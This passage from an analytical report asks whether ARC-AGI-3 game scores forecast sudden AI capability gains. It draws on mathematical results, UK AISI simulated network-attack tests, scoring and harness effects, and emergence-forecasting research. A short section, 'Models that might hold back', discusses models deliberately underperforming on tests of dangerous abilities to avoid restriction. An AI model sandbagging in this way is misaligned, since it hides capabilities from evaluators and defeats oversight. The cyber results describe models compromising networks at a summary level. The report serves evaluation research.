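| May | An internal OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | None published | 0.5% |
| By 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol proves the cycle double cover conjecture | 7.8% | 30.2% |
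| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra takes over a hardened simulated network | 62.7% | 79% |

In 1946, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved his conjecture about the answer, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. At the time, the best published ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.5%. The first score clearly above the floor came five to ten weeks later, depending on which day in May one counts from.

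From the public's point of view, this fits the hypothesis that scores lag behind effects. Anyone who took the low scores to mean that AI was far from original research would have been wrong within two months of the benchmark's launch. This is weaker evidence about the games themselves, because nobody published a score for the model that found the disproof. The low scores came from other models, which were already publicly available. If OpenAI had tried the games on its internal model in May, it might have seen a high score. In that case, secrecy would have caused the lag, and OpenAI's own staff would not have seen it.

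GPT-5.6 Sol provides a better comparison because the same model proved the cycle double cover conjecture but scored the equivalent of about four out of 55 on the games. The conjecture concerns networks of points and links in which no single link holds two parts together. It states that every such network has a collection of closed loops that uses each link exactly twice.

Much of that gap came from the harness, since OpenAI's two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, not far below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Sol also beat *Pokémon FireRed* and, with OpenAI's Codex software, won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after Sol's training data ended. A sequel shares a lot with the original, so that win is only partly a test of novelty, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Sol could barely play an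 unfamiliar game.

A second explanation would apply even if the harness were perfect. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well in fields where they have enough background knowledge and an exact check shows whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions. A mathematician also states the problem at the outset, whereas a player of these games has to discover the goal. On this view, a model could prove conjectures for years without learning to play the games, or learn the games without getting better at proofs. The benchmark would then have no steady relation to mathematical progress, rather than lagging behind it.

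One way to tell these hypotheses apart is to check whether the scores rise at a similar interval after each major mathematical result, as they should if they lag. The record has only two such results, and a score is missing for one of the models. Lag better describes what the public saw between May and September, because the scores did rise soon after the results. But almost every test of AI improved over those months, so a rise a few weeks after the proofs does not show that the two were connected.

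The scores were no better a guide to hacking ability in the spring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defences. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Opus 4.6 had the top ARC-AGI-3 score at launch, slightly above the score GPT-5.5 later got, so ranking the two models by their scores on the games would have put the weaker attacker first. Such a mismatch is to be expected when scores are near the bottom of the scale, because their order is mostly noise.

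### A network that Sol could not break into

The evidence from the autumn is more favourable to the benchmark. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. The designers had planted weaknesses for an attacker to find in The Last Ones but planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network's builders had modelled likely threats and had its security design reviewed.

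EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore show what the models can do under favourable conditions, and an attacker using the public versions would face more obstacles.

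The same two OpenAI models had scored far apart on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September, with Astra at 62.7% and Sol at 7.8%. The standard harness alone does not explain the difference, because Astra was also far ahead without it. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's memory settings, while Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games with a similar arrangement. The exact gap is uncertain because the game sets differ. The models were only 2.5 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, which would have given little reason to expect such different results on a hardened network.

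The 89 days between 3 September and 1 December do not measure advance warning, because they separate two publications about Astra, a model that already had its hacking ability on the first date. If AISI had run and published its test on the day of release, the interval would have been zero. Both tests registered a large change between the same two models, which is consistent with the hypothesis that scores move with capability but does not show that the score on the games moved first.

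The September score could still have been useful to someone defending a network, who had almost thirteen weeks between that score and the institute's report. They would have had to infer from a set of puzzle games that Astra was also much better at breaking into computers. That inference was right, but few people seem to have drawn it with confidence. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP report, says the speed of progress had caught the institute off guard. Its staff had specialised tests and access to the models, and ARC Prize had published Astra's score on the games months before.

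More direct evidence was also available. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on real software and hardware, again without planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. On a separate set of multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. The tests also showed where the improvement stopped, which the games could not have shown. Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and it was almost no better than Sol at evading detection.

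A defender who could see Irregular's results would have learned little more about hacking from ARC-AGI-3. The games would have been more useful for dangers that nobody had built a test for, where a broad gain in handling unfamiliar problems might be the only clue. The Zero Energy comparison gives that idea some support, because the games' designers did not have computer security in mind, but it does not show how well the inference would work in areas such as biology or persuasion.

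### No notice from Astra's own score

Astra's score on the games appeared on the day OpenAI began to release the model, so it gave the public no earlier notice. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's plan to start with a limited set of organisations and extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Most customers therefore had a few days after seeing the score before they could use the model.

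ARC Prize's rules make this timing likely. The foundation can test a model before its release under a confidentiality agreement, but it commits to publishing the score no later than 30 days after the release, and sponsors cannot extend that deadline. The rule prevents a company from hiding a bad result, but it was not designed to give the public early notice.

The public did get a warning about Astra from another kind of test. On 7 August, 27 days before the release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the danger level above the one it had assigned to Sol. OpenAI announced stricter security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. The post was about coding and hacking,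 and did not mention any novelty benchmark scores.

The strongest case for ARC-AGI-3 as an early warning rests on other models' scores. Opus 5's score of 30.2% came out on 24 July, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Together with Sol's result, it showed that models from two companies had risen above floor-level scores within 15 days of each other. An observer could have reasoned that the change was not limited to one laboratory, and that the next large model from any leading company might score much higher. This would have been a real warning, almost six weeks before Astra's release.

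The same reasoning would have failed for other developers. ARC Prize lists xAI's Grok 4.5 at 0.32% a week after Sol's result, and Grok 4.6 at 2.11% in August. In October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42%. The July scores were a good sign of what OpenAI and Anthropic would do next, but an observer would have had to know which companies they applied to.

### Too few independent cases

All the comparisons with mathematics and Zero Energy involve models from one company. Successive models from the same developer usually improve at almost everything, so Astra would have outscored Sol on nearly any unsaturated test. The agreement between the game scores and the hacking results is therefore weak evidence of a special link between the two. A more demanding check would compare models with uneven abilities, which a novelty benchmark and a conventional benchmark rank differently.

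Several models score high on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but low on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, listed in November, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. If these models fail on Zero Energy while models with lower puzzle scores but higher game scores succeed, the games measure something relevant that the puzzles do not. Testing Opus 5 would also be informative, because its score of 30.2% lies between Sol's and Astra's. AISI expects to test models from other companies. A failure by Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest score on the standard harness, would be strong evidence against using the games to predict hacking ability.

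The chronology also has a gap, because ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, or for Fable 5.1, released around the start of September. Fable 5 scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 on 9 June, a month before Sol's result. It may have been able to do well on the games too, since a Hacker News comment by westurner quotes the makers of a harness called Schema as reaching 99% on the public set with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But a harness can contain a lot of human help, and Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% without it, so this is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would have done on the standard harness. If ARC Prize had tested Fable 5 in June and found a score of 20% or 30%, the first clear signal would have come twelve weeks before Astra instead of eight.

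## How scoring rules and test set-ups create or hide a jump

OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks in the summer of 2026. The rule that turns moves into points can account for part of a rise like that, and a change of harness can raise a score by itself. The scoring rule and the harness can also keep a score near zero while the model improves. Anyone using the scores as a warning needs to know how large these effects are.

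### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing marking

Researchers were arguing about artificial jumps well before ARC-AGI-3 existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that small language models lacked and large ones had. They called these abilities emergent and held that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

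A year after Wei's paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules caused most of these jumps. They started from the finding that a model's error on each token falls smoothly as the model grows. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *c* a positive constant and *α* a negative one. The first line below gives the chance *p* of getting one token right, and the second gives the approximate score when an answer counts only if all *L* tokens are right.

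```
p        = exp( −(N/c)^α )
accuracy ≈ p^L
```

Suppose four models of increasing size get 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of digits right. On five-digit answers, where every digit must be right, they will score about 0.2%, 3%, 17% and 59%. Someone who saw only these scores would think the first two models could hardly add and the fourth was a breakthrough, although digit accuracy rose by 20 percentage points each time.

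Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on two arithmetic tasks with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they added more test questions, they could see that even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing marking rules.

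Partial credit can mislead too. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit off by one, so a score based on matching digits rates them equally, although 22 is much closer to 21. A model could therefore keep gaining partial credit without learning to add. Berti and colleagues object that the graph with the extra test questions looks smooth mainly because of its logarithmic scale. On that graph, accuracy on the longer sums still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% between one model size and the next.

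Later experiments found that improvement on some tests starts late and abruptly regardless of the scoring rule. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of three sizes and tested them throughout training. On four of twelve tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had fallen to about 2.2. On two of those four, both sets of exam questions, they also measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which began to rise at the same threshold. After the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so only the start of the improvement was sudden.

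Luck in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared many training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, the runs split into two distinct groups, one that learned the task and one that failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size would probably have seen a jump. Developers of the largest models can't afford to repeat a training run hundreds of times, so the public sees the result of only one run per generation, and an ability may appear a generation early or late by chance.

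Marking rules explain many of the reported jumps, but not all. Even a jump caused by a marking rule can matter for early warning, because some dangers are also all-or-nothing. For example, an attack on a computer network might need 32 steps in a row. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot retry, about 3% of its attacks will succeed. At 98% per step, 52% will. Both the score for whole attacks and the damage would jump between those two rates. A tester who also recorded the success rate for single steps would have had advance warning of the jump.

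Lubana and colleagues distinguish broad jumps from narrow ones. They propose calling an ability emergent only if several tasks improve at the same time because the model has learned a structure the tasks share. In their experiments with an artificial language, scores on several tasks began to rise just after the model learned the grammar. Under their definition, a jump on one benchmark would be a reason to check other tests immediately.

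### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into points

ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for partly finished games, which should make its scores smoother than a pass-or-fail test's. But its other rules have a strong opposite effect. The score for a level depends on *h*, the median number of moves among the human testers who finished it, and *a*, the number the AI system needed.

```
level score = ( the smaller of 1.15 and h/a )²
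```

Suppose that the human figure for a level is 42 moves.

| Moves by the AI system | Efficiency (*h*/*a*) | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.3 | 9% |
| 84 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 60 | 0.7 | 49% |
| 42 | 1.0 | 100% |

Because the scoring rule uses a square, a model gains 16 points by improving from 0.3 to 0.5, 24 from 0.5 to 0.7, and 51 from 0.7 to 1.0, though the last step is only 1.5 times as large as the others. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a linear rule would give half credit to a system that used twice as many moves as a person, making it hard to tell nearly human play from clearly worse play.

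The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut from distorting the result. Because it applies before squaring, a level completed very quickly can score up to 132%, although ARC Prize's descriptions give 115% as the maximum. The difference rarely matters, because a fast level can only make up for slow ones in the same game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a system that clears four levels out of five cannot score more than 66.7% for the game, however well it plays them.

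That figure follows from the weights. In a five-level game, the first level counts for one fifteenth of the score, the second for two fifteenths, and the last for five fifteenths. Players must clear the levels in order. A model that cleared the first two levels of every such game at half a person's efficiency would score only 5%. Most of the public games have more than five levels, so its score on them would be lower.

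ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level, because long runs are expensive. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level that took so long would earn less than 4% anyway. The effect on that level is small, but the model also loses every level after it. A model that could play every level of a five-level game at human efficiency except the second, where it needed six times the human number of moves, would score 87% without the cut-off and 7% with it.

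The scoring rule has changed since the benchmark's first version. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the median player would replace the second-best one as the baseline, and that the cap on a level's score would rise from 100% to 115%. The foundation estimated the combined effect at about half a percentage point. That would hardly matter for a score of 60%, but the best model at launch scored 0.50% in total, and when scores are this low, a small rule change can be as large as the score itself.

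### How steady progress can look like a leap

The next table applies these rules to an invented series of models playing five-level games. Each model has a fixed chance of clearing any level it reaches, and that chance rises by 20 percentage points from one model to the next. In the middle column, the models play every cleared level at human efficiency. In the last column, their efficiency also rises, from 0.3 to 0.5 and so on.

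| Chance of clearing each level reached | Score at human efficiency | Score if efficiency rises as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 3.0% |
| 70% | 30.1% | 14.7% |
| 90% | 68.6% | 55.5% |

The scores in the last column stay low and then jump, although nothing in the models changed suddenly. The first two equal steps together add 14 points, and the third adds 41. Using the same column in reverse converts the real scores of 7.8% and 62.7% into chances of about 62% and 92%. On this reading, the underlying ability rose by about half while the score rose eightfold.

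The actual rise was probably less of an illusion than that. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend to make little progress until they understand a game, then play about as efficiently as humans. That pattern fits the middle column better than the last one, and it makes the squaring matter less than the order of the levels. A model may also come to understand a whole game all at once, in which case a sudden rise in its score accurately reflects its ability. The games also differ in difficulty, so a steadily improving model might solve many of them within a short period.

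ARC Prize could largely settle the question by publishing, next to the final score, how many levels each model cleared and how many moves it took. Observers can already get some of this from the replays on its results pages. They would have learned more from a count of cleared levels during the months when scores were near zero. Clearing the opening level of one five-level game adds only 0.12 percentage points to the score on the 55 semi-private games, so the difference between 0.2% and 0.5% amounts to two or three opening levels.

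### What the harness lets a model remember

The standard harness sends a model the past screens and its own visible replies, but discards the private reasoning that came before each reply. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds about 42 screens. On a level where a person needs 42 moves, a model can make 210 before the cut-off, and the harness will have dropped its first discoveries long before then.

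OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh after each move, because it could see its past moves but not the reasoning behind them. One setting kept the reasoning, and another, called compaction, replaced old material with a summary instead of deleting it. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so its result does not show which setting helped more.

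In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) separated the two for another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the public games.

| Harness | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard: invites the model to take notes, drops old turns | 9% |
| Invites notes, summarises old turns | 63% |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation to take notes | 36% |
| Provider adapter: summarises and keeps the hidden reasoning | 72% |

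Summaries and notes together recovered most of the gap without access to hidden reasoning. If this result holds, a tester could offer both to all models on equal terms, because every company's model can write them. But the evidence is thin. Lencevicius counted only one run of each harness on each game, though two runs of one game under the standard harness scored 58% and 18%. He also picked games on which the adapter was known to help.

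His separate experiment on memory provides much stronger evidence. He wrote 200 short episodes in which a model learns a fact early and needs it later, with ten possible answers. With the full history, OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna was right every time. When the harness dropped the early turns, the model still got every answer right if it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% if it could not. A small Anthropic model got all 200 right when it could look the fact up and none when it could not.

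In an ARC-AGI-3 game, much of what a player learns is of the second sort, because the player works out the rules from events on earlier levels and can't go back to check. The loss should therefore lower scores most on late levels, which carry most of the points. In ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public games, the model cleared 39 of the 47 early levels it reached with the standard harness, and 47 of 50 with the adapter. From the fourth level on, it cleared 15 of 26 with the standard harness and 63 of 75 with the adapter. Lencevicius cautions that these rates largely reflect where each run stopped, since a run ends at its first failure.

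ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. The best run cost $18,817 with the adapter and $26,098 with the standard harness. More reasoning did not always help with the standard harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but 17.5% at low effort. This may be because, without private reasoning, the model did its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

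The same harness can affect some models' scores more than others'. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three leading models on long software and research tasks, using five methods of shortening the history. Under the methods that discarded more material, some models' scores fell by up to 20 points, while others' didn't fall at all. A model that copes well with lost history may therefore move up the ARC-AGI-3 ranking without being better at learning new games.

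The Duke University custom harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game (TR87) but left it at 0.0% on another (BP35). The harness let the model write Python code to search its own record of moves. ARC Prize had asked for general harnesses built around three public games, which did not include TR87 or BP35. The TR87 result suggests that gains from engineered harnesses sometimes carry over to unseen games, though *ARC-AGI-3* takes the contrast between the two games as proof that they do not. BP35 is also one of the hardest public games for people, with 2 of 14 testers finishing it, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87.

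None of these figures can be used to compare a public score with a semi-private one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. The scores cannot be converted either, because ARC Prize's own documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The benchmark paper describes the public games as easier, while the foundation's current testing policy describes them as harder.

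### Models that might hold back

A model could also score low because it recognised the test and did worse on purpose. In experiments, language models have answered below their ability when they were instructed to or given a reason to. Recognition is plausible here too, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted. But the test set-up is a simpler explanation for the low ARC-AGI-3 scores. Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning, and a model that was failing deliberately could have failed with either harness. Other models might still underperform on purpose, or do so on other tests, especially tests of dangerous abilities, where a high score might lead a developer to restrict the model. A benchmark can't warn of an ability that the model hides, so testers need to compare scores with what the same model does in ordinary work.

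### Neutral settings or production settings

ARC Prize wants a minimal harness so that scores reflect the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who build software around it. Identical conditions also let it compare companies. The foundation argues that a future AGI should need only its own notes, just as the human testers managed without special tools.

OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. Its models learn to play, write and program with access to their earlier reasoning, and they keep that access in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. OpenAI argues that a harness that deletes this reasoning handicaps the models in a way that no customer's model is. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the two settings contain no knowledge of the games, and any developer who uses its interface can switch them on.

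François Chollet accepted much of this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to all users of a model. Companies would then test under different conditions, which he called a potential "parity issue" but considered acceptable if the settings and costs were clear. ARC Prize has since allowed for both conditions in its testing policy, with separate, labelled results.

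If an early-warning system could use only one set-up, production settings would be the better choice. They are closer to what customers, and attackers who pose as customers, will have. A model's score also rises above the benchmark's floor sooner with these settings. In July 2026, an observer might still have dismissed Sol's score on the public games with the official harness, but could hardly have dismissed its score with the settings that OpenAI sells. A rise that comes from better memory tools is not a false alarm if the same tools improve the model's other work.

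The standard harness is more useful for tracking later advances, because OpenAI's two Astra models still have room to improve on it. They are already at the top of the scale with provider harnesses, so further advances can't show up in those scores. Using the standard harness throughout also keeps the series consistent. The rise from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 looks like 92 points instead of 55 when the two scores come from different harnesses.

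Running both harnesses would let an observer tell some of these cases apart. If both scores rise, the model has probably improved. If only the adapter score rises, better memory tools are the more likely cause, and the next question is whether they help outside the games. For Astra, the best run with each harness cost about $45,000 in total, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size but a lot for a small nonprofit that tests many models.

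The most useful unpublished scores are the adapter scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the semi-private games. Both models scored close to zero with the standard harness in the spring of 2026. If they reach 10% or 20% with an adapter, the advance that seemed to begin in July was already under way in May, and the standard harness hid it for two months. If they stay near zero, the summer jump was real. ARC Prize can run this test as long as the companies keep the old models available.

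## Experiments on predicting sudden gains before they appear

A model that scores 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 might be one training run away from playing well, or many years away. Researchers might be able to tell which if a real jump in capability builds up inside a model before its score rises. Several groups have looked for signs of this buildup, mostly in small models that they can train many times and inspect at any stage.

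### Abilities that need many parts

One theory of abrupt learning assumes that a model separately learns the skills that a task requires. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, for example, a player who understands the controls and plans well still loses if they don't work out the goal.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, turned this idea into a formula. Suppose that in each period of training a model has a chance *p* of learning any part it still lacks, that it never forgets a part, and that the full ability needs all *n* parts. This is the chance that it has the full ability after *t* periods:

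```
P = ( 1 − (1 − p)^t )^n
```

The expression inside the outer brackets is the chance that the model has learned one particular part. The table uses a 10% chance per period and an ability with ten parts.

| Periods of training | Chance of having one given part | Chance of having all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 88% | 27% |
| 30 | 96% | 65% |
| 40 | 99% | 86% |

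After ten periods, a test of the full ability would show almost nothing, although a typical model would already have six or seven of the ten parts. Over the next twenty periods, the chance of having the full ability would rise to 65%. Tests of the separate parts would have given advance warning of this rise.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use a related theory to estimate roughly when models should be able to combine skills as they scale up. If a model handles single skills reasonably well, a model at ten times the scale should handle pairs of skills equally well, and another tenfold increase should extend this to sets of four. Because these are minimum gains, the theory gives the latest point at which a combination should appear, but someone preparing for a danger needs to know the earliest.

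Real training runs fit the idea of composition fairly well. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 53 simple tasks for *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combinations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested versions of language models saved during training, from four model families, and found that the models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

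In 54 of 76 comparisons, the models learned a combination no earlier than its parts. In 19 they learned it before one of the parts, and in three before both. An observer who waited for the models to learn both parts before raising an alarm would have been late in more than a quarter of the comparisons.

Liu and colleagues could also estimate how well a model did on a combination without testing the model on it, by comparing the model's internal activity on that task with its activity on others. But they needed examples that the model had answered correctly, and they used its scores on the other tasks at the same stage of training, so the method can't reveal an ability that the model has yet to gain.

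### When enough pieces connect

Lubana and colleagues explain abrupt learning with percolation theory, which physicists use to study how random links join scattered points into a network. The first links create small clusters. Near a certain threshold, a few more links merge these into one cluster that covers much of the network.

In their artificial language, the points are things and properties, and a sentence that mentions a thing with a property links the two. Suppose a model is trained on sentences in which a man walks, a man is stoic and a lawyer walks, but none in which a lawyer is stoic. A chain still runs from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", so the model can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. No chain connects "lawyer" to "rings", which appears only with "telephone". As the model trains on more sentences, short chains join up, and the number of inferences it can make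 rises abruptly.

For *E* things and *K* properties, the threshold is about √(*E* × *K*) links. The main experiment had 900 things and 18,000 properties, so the threshold was about 4,000 links. If the formula is right, quadrupling the number of properties should double the training a model needs before the ability appears, which the researchers could test.

The prediction held when the researchers measured whether models matched things with suitable properties. It failed for a related task, putting scrambled sentences back in order. On that task, the delay grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties would mean eight times as much training. The square-root rule would have predicted only twice as much, a quarter of the training needed. The researchers have no explanation for the difference.

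*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) combines the two accounts. In its model, learning a skill requires all the simpler skills beneath it, and two skills can combine only if enough separate paths connect them. On either account, an observer should measure the components as well as the final score. ARC Prize did something like this in June, when it noted that Claude Opus 4.8 recognised objects in the games but settled on the wrong goals. But nobody has a complete list of the components for unfamiliar games, whereas the percolation researchers knew the components of their language because they had designed it.

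Even a sensitive measure of the final ability may show no sign of a sudden gain in advance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied public models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each size. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and the others learned it at widely different times. The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed very small until it suddenly jumped.

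The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it uses. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the previous saved version of the model, that version gained most of the ability. This shows what the earlier version lacked, but the method could not have predicted the jump, because the patterns had to come from the later version.

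### Fine-tuning weak models to forecast stronger ones

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task, to bring out traces of an ability in models that still score at chance. They found that models too weak to do a task from a few examples in the prompt could begin to do it after fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models could do it.

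They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss, the training loss from its initial training on text. This loss falls predictably as developers use more computing power. They took many saved versions of a small model and fine-tuned them on different amounts of material. They then fitted two formulas:

```
score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B
E     = k × (log D)^α + C
```

In the first formula, *L* is the model's loss and *B* is the score it would get by guessing. The score stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*, the point of emergence. The score then rises with slope *A* as the loss keeps falling. The second formula, the "emergence law", describes how *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*. The constants *k*, *α* and *C* are fitted to the data.

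Suppose that scores start to rise at a loss of 2.1 when models are fine-tuned on 4,096 examples, 2.0 with 1,024 and 1.9 with 256. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers that loss by 0.1. Extending the pattern by three more cuts gives a loss of 1.6 with four examples, about as many as an ordinary prompt might contain. The forecast is that models will gain the ability without fine-tuning once their loss falls to 1.6.

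Snell and colleagues fitted the law to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models from the same series with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. When they fitted it to all the small-model data, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. They then left the strongest small versions out of the fit to see how early a forecast would still have worked.

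| Benchmark | What it tests | How much more training compute the forecast reached |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from still weaker models missed by more than 0.1. On GSM8K, one forecast failed, probably because of noise, even though a forecast from weaker models had succeeded. If a developer's training compute grew fourfold each year, the best of these results would give about a year's notice and the worst less than six months. A developer whose next model used ten times as much compute would get no reliable forecast for it.

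OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but those models already scored above chance. Predicting an ability is much harder when the smaller models score no better than chance.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder test, the programming benchmark APPS. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. The researchers forecast that the ability to solve them would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 model was that large, so nobody could check the forecast.

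The four successful forecasts were also retrospective. The researchers chose tasks that larger models had already learned, so their experiments couldn't measure how often the method would predict an ability that never appeared.

### Measuring false alarms

Measuring a false-alarm rate requires training runs in which the ability cannot appear. Howe (2026) created 33 such runs in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. The ability was induction, continuing a pattern by copying what followed it earlier. For example, a model that has read "Ada Lovelace" once can use induction to predict "Lovelace" the next time it reads "Ada".

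Induction has a known precursor. A model first forms a component that looks back at the previous word, then a second component that builds on the first to copy the continuation (Kendiukhov, 2025, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*). Howe's alarm went off when a score for the first component reached 0.10.

Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different random starting points. They gained induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the gain, or about 15% of the training up to then. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs from earliest to latest just as accurately, but its median lead was only 50 steps, when the jump was already beginning.

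In the blocked runs, Howe prevented the model from learning induction, either by removing the repetition it would learn from in the training text or by using a model with one layer, when induction needs two. Any alarm in these runs was therefore false. At first there were no alarms, partly because attending to the previous word was of little use to the model without repetition.

Howe then designed a second artificial language in which the previous word was useful in its own right. The precursor now formed whether or not induction could follow, and the simple alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs. A combined indicator, which also required that the model had started to do slightly better on repeated text, gave no false alarms in either language and had a median lead of 1,900 steps in the second. The two lead times come from different languages, so they do not show that the combined indicator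 gives earlier warning.

Howe calls the false-alarm rates certified, but there are too few runs to support that. With no false alarms in 33 runs, the true rate could still be about 9%. For the ten blocked runs in the harder language, it could be as high as 26%. A false-alarm rate near 10% can make most alarms false when real jumps are rare, as the earlier example with 100 quarters showed.

The forecasting rules worked well on new runs. Howe pre-registered them in a public code repository before the data existed, although no outside body held the record. One rule predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new language of the original kind.

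The fixed interval then failed when Howe changed how fast the models learned. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and induction, as did halving the amount of text per step. A proportional rule fitted better, placing induction at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 10,000, the rule predicts induction at about step 11,900, within a range of 11,100 to 13,600. Its predictions were correct in all five runs of a further blind test.

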